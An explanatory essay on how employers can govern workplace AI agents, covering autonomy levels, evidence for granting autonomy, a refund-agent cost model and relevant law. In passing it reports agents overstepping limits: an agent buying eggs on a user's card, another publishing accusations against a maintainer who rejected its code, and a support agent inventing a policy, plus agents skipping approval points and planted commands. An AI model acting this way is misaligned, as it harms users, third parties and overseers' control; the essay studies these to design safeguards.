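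The case against fully autonomous agents depends on how they are defined. Mitchell and colleagues mainly define them as systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. An ordinary coding agent on a sealed test machine with no passwords is therefore fully autonomous by the table but not by the main definition. Few employers would want an agent that can override its limits, so the case is easy to accept under the main definition. Under the table's broader definition, it would rule out tools that many software companies already use productively.

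An agent's ability to write code is also a poor guide to the harm it can cause at work. An invoice agent that can only call a fixed payment tool ranks below the top level in the table, but it can still pay the wrong supplier.

The claim that risk grows with the control people give up is plausible if nothing replaces the person, but sometimes software does the person's job better. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous ones than the testers did. Letting the check decide instead of people would have reduced the risk from those commands. Mitchell and colleagues argue from values and earlier literature and do not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy, so their analysis cannot show how much control people should keep in a particular job.

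Their best example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. Human judgement was valuable here because the stakes were enormous and people had independent evidence to check. The example supports keeping people in charge of a few irreversible decisions, but it is weak evidence about routine ones, such as a clerk's two-hundredth refund approval of the day.

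### Letting an agent earn more autonomy

A new employee usually starts with supervised or reversible work and gets more responsibility after showing good judgement. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar process for agents. The company first sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. It then collects evidence from simulations, restricted live use or "shadow mode", in which people do the real work and the company compares the agent's output with theirs. The agent may request more authority, but it cannot decide whether the evidence is enough or raise its own ceiling.

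*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies the idea to each skill separately, so an agent that handles refunds well gets no extra freedom to change prices. An agent gains autonomy only with evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person, but loses it automatically when quality falls, because waiting for a person would leave the agent with authority it no longer merits.

*Soei* (2026) sets out what the evidence might be for coding agents. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent only suggests code and a person applies every change. At a middle level, the agent edits files without approval for each step, and a person reviews only the claims about its work that software has marked as unverified or contested. At the highest level, the agent can deploy code within a set policy. At this level, the company must have a signed record of where each piece of work came from, a log it can replay,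 and a mechanism that revokes the agent's authority if test results get worse.

These proposals use evidence carefully, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent completes n independent actions without causing harm, its true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. A thousand faultless refunds therefore rule out only a rate much above one in 333. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a company would need about three million faultless refunds, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. Evidence can justify more autonomy where errors are small and frequent enough to measure, but rarely where an error could be catastrophic.

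Evidence about an agent also goes out of date. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that companies move their databases and change their data formats after testing an agent. A newer model may not be more consistent, since the paper also finds that consistency has improved little from one generation to the next. If the company replaces the model, part of the old record describes a different system. Repeating the tests after each change, as *Soei* proposes, reduces this problem if the tests resemble the real work.

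A good record can even create a hazard by making people less watchful. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. A company that gives an agent more autonomy because of its good record should not count on people to watch the agent as closely as before.

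### Whether lower autonomy prevents harm

Wang and colleagues found every kind of failure at both low and high autonomy. They argue that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes but does not determine whether one occurs. A low-autonomy product can leave no time to react. When Apple's software summarised news alerts about a darts semi-final, nobody could intervene before it told users that a player had won the championship, though the final had not yet been played.

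The same argument applies to approval points and safety tests. An agent may skip an approval point, the company may not have put one before the action that matters, or the reviewer may stop reading what they approve. A safety test of the model alone can miss failures in which the agent misreads an ordinary request that its user could have clarified.

This warning is useful, but the evidence does not support its strongest version. Finding every kind of failure at low autonomy does not show that failures are as frequent or as serious there as at higher autonomy. One of the study's examples suggests they can be less serious. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent able only to report would have given him a list. Even if the list had contained a mistake, he would not have been charged.

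A company can therefore reduce some harms by lowering autonomy, especially those caused by irreversible actions. It should then look for the failures that remain or become more likely, such as a reviewer's inattention. The three positions conflict less than they appear to. An employer can set a permanent limit on autonomy, allow more autonomy within it when there is good evidence, and still add safeguards for the people who supervise, though it is harder to decide which safeguard suits each action.

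### A refund agent with 1,000 payments a day

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 refunds a day. Five are wrong, each costing the company $200, so it loses $1,000 a day.

The company could hold each refund for a day before sending it. If this lets staff cancel 80 percent of the wrong ones, the loss falls to $200. Alternatively, staff could check each refund before approving it. If they catch 70 percent of the errors, the loss falls to $300. But at one minute per refund, the checking takes nearly 17 hours a day, more than two full-time shifts. At $30 an hour, that costs $500, so the company is only $200 a day better off than with no safeguard.

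The delay looks much better, but customers who receive too much will seldom complain, so the company would need software to find errors by comparing each refund with the original order during the day's wait. Honest customers would also get their money a day later.

Now suppose that ten of the daily refunds go to wholesale customers. One wholesale refund in 10,000 sends $500,000 to a fraudster's account, and nobody notices until the real customer asks for the money weeks later. This happens about once in 1,000 working days, for an average loss of $500 a day. The company has a 22 percent chance of losing $500,000 at least once in a year of 250 working days, and it might not survive that. A manager who ranks problems by average loss would still deal with routine errors first, because they cause twice the average loss.

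| Safeguard | Routine loss per day | Approval or phone time per day | Chance of a $500,000 loss within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | None | 22% |
| One-day delay | $200 | None | 22% |
| Approval of every refund | $300 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 7% |
| One-day delay, and a call to each wholesale customer | $200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2.5% |

The last row assumes that a call takes ten minutes and reveals 90 percent of the false accounts. The delay alone does not reduce the large loss, because the error is discovered too late. Requiring approval for every refund helps, but the reviewer then spends most of the time on small payments. Having the reviewer check only the ten large refunds takes far less time and protects the company better.

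The company could go further and have the bank block any refund above $10,000 from the agent's login. The agent could then no longer make those refunds, but a person who makes the wholesale refunds can also fall for a false account.

Even with no safeguard, the company has a 78 percent chance of getting through the first year without a large loss. A good first year would therefore be weak evidence that a manager could safely give the agent more freedom.

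### Different safeguards for automation and augmentation

If the refund agent works alone, it can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone looks. If it only drafts refunds for a clerk, she can catch its errors, but only as long as she keeps reading the drafts. La Malfa and colleagues therefore recommend governing the two arrangements separately. They propose hard fail-safes, clear audit trails and an incident response plan for automation. For augmentation, they propose a protected right to override the agent, regular skill assessments, and work designed so that people do more than approve recommendations.

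Most of their scenarios about lost capability describe workers who stop questioning the agent's output or judging it independently, which suggests why skill matters so much in the second case. These are only forecasts, but the experiments with reviewers and programmers make the concern reasonable.

A strict division would go too far, however. Most of the scenarios about erroneous actions also involve augmentation, so a clerk who works with an agent needs payment limits and logs as well as practice. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that many real arrangements are mixed. If the refund company automated small refunds and had a clerk handle large ones, it would need both kinds of safeguard, and a more reliable agent for the automated part. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, and points out that coding assistants became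 popular despite imperfect reliability because they augment a person's work.

### What official guidance asks a company to do

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework to guide organisations that deploy AI agents. It creates no new legal duties. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's ministry for digital development (MDDI), calls the framework the first of its kind. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* and FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* describe the framework's four parts.

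First, a company should choose suitable tasks for the agent and limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data. For the refund agent, this means writing down the largest refund it may make and which customer records it may open. Second, the company should define the important points at which a person must approve an action, such as a refund to a new bank account. Third, it should apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, which would include retesting it after a change of model. Fourth, it should tell the people who use the agent what it can do and train them to use it responsibly. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework's developers also warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has worked reliably in the past, so an approval point alone would not fully meet the framework's purpose.

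The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. To follow it, the refund company would name a person responsible for the agent, describe what the agent does and whom it could harm, measure its error rate, and decide which risks to reduce or accept. That person also needs the power to switch the agent off. The framework predates most workplace agents, and in January 2026 NIST was still asking the public for advice on how to secure them.

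Both frameworks leave the hardest choices to the company. A manager has to decide for herself, for example, whether the right limit is $200 or $2,000, because that depends on her error rates and on how much the company can afford to lose.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include systems for hiring, promotion and dismissal, for assigning tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring performance. An agent that only refunds customers would normally not be high-risk. Luna, which recommended dismissing a shop employee, probably would be if the shop were in the EU, as would software that scores the clerk who checks the refunds.

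A company that uses such a system under its own authority is a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes deployers' duties, which include following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system, keeping its logs for at least six months, and reporting risks and incidents. Deployers must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the people who oversee the system to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the necessary support. An untrained clerk who is not allowed to reject a recommendation would not meet this standard. But the article does not limit how many recommendations a person may have to judge in a day. A company could appoint a qualified overseer and still overload her, though she might argue that necessary support includes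 enough time.

Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use at the workplace, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's website. This duty does not require employers to obtain agreement. National law may require more, because the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better.

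These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, and National Law Review confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment. The table shows the dates that matter most to employers, as of December 2026.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
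| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must label deepfakes and certain AI-generated publications on matters of public interest |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk employment systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, whatever their age |

The first two rules are in force, but the duties to provide competent oversight and inform workers do not yet apply. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* explains that the labelling rule covers publications only when no person has exercised editorial control. A company must therefore already label public-interest reports that its agent publishes unchecked. If its agent ranks job applicants, the oversight and information duties will apply only when the main high-risk rules take effect.

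Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Companies often change the models and tools their agents use, so whether an employer has to comply may depend on whether a routine model update counts as a substantial modification.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which is one of the ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Orrick explains that AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. A company could not safely rely on this exception for an agent that guides warehouse staff around forklifts, even if it bought the agent to save time.

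### Workplace safety and discrimination law

Employers already have safety duties that apply to AI, even without AI-specific legislation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and it makes no exception for hazards that software creates. If an AI agent sets a pace at which warehouse workers keep getting hurt, the employer cannot defend itself by saying that no manager chose the pace. But the duty is poorly suited to harms such as lost skills or moderate stress.

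European law is broader. A 1989 directive requires employers to protect workers' health in every aspect of their work, assess the risks, and consult workers about how new technology affects their safety and health. An employer planning to have each person supervise ten agents therefore has reason to assess the strain and ask the staff about it beforehand.

Recent American state laws mostly concern discrimination. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep related records for four years. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took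 effect, so employers there should check its current text and starting date. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools.

These laws would cover an agent that rejects applicants over 50, but not one that deletes a database. They can also apply when an agent only drafts a shortlist and a manager makes the final choice, so employers can't rely on augmentation to avoid them.

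### Who pays when an agent does harm

A company will usually be responsible to its customers for what its software tells them. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the website stated the real policy, which did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

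Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

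Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an AI support agent for the coding product Cursor, signing itself "Sam", told customers about a policy that did not exist. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. The reasoning in Moffatt's case would probably also cover a customer who lost money by relying on such a message.

People sometimes overstate what the decision settles. Other courts do not have to follow it, and it concerned false information, not an action. Moffatt also acted honestly, whereas someone who tricked a refund agent into sending $5,000 he knew he was not owed could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the agent.

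The law is less clear when an agent makes a bad deal. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A company therefore cannot cancel a purchase merely because no employee saw it. But if its agent agreed to pay $90,000 for goods worth $900, the company could argue that the seller must have noticed the mistake. Courts have old rules for obvious errors but have had few chances to apply them to agents that negotiate.

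In most of the United States, workers' compensation insurance pays for an injured worker's medical care and part of her lost wages, no matter who was at fault. In return, she usually cannot sue her employer, though she may be able to sue the maker of a defective machine. This system works for an injury like a broken arm, but it offers little to a clerk whose skills have faded or who loses her job over an AI agent's mistake.

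Third parties have the hardest time winning damages, because they have no contract with the company and often did not know that an agent was involved. Wang and colleagues give the example of a volunteer who maintained a software project and rejected code from an AI agent. The agent searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. To win damages, someone in his position would generally have to show that a person or company was at fault. The agent's owner could argue that nobody foresaw the post, and the volunteer could respond that it was careless to let an agent publish accusations about real people without a check. Courts have no settled rule for deciding which argument should win.

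The company that deployed the agent may try to recover its loss from the developer, but their contract may limit what the developer owes. In hiring, applicants may be able to sue the supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could continue his discrimination claim against a supplier of screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

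The EU has made it easier for some victims to bring claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of data used for work. A company in PocketOS's position would still have to rely on its contracts, insurance and backups.
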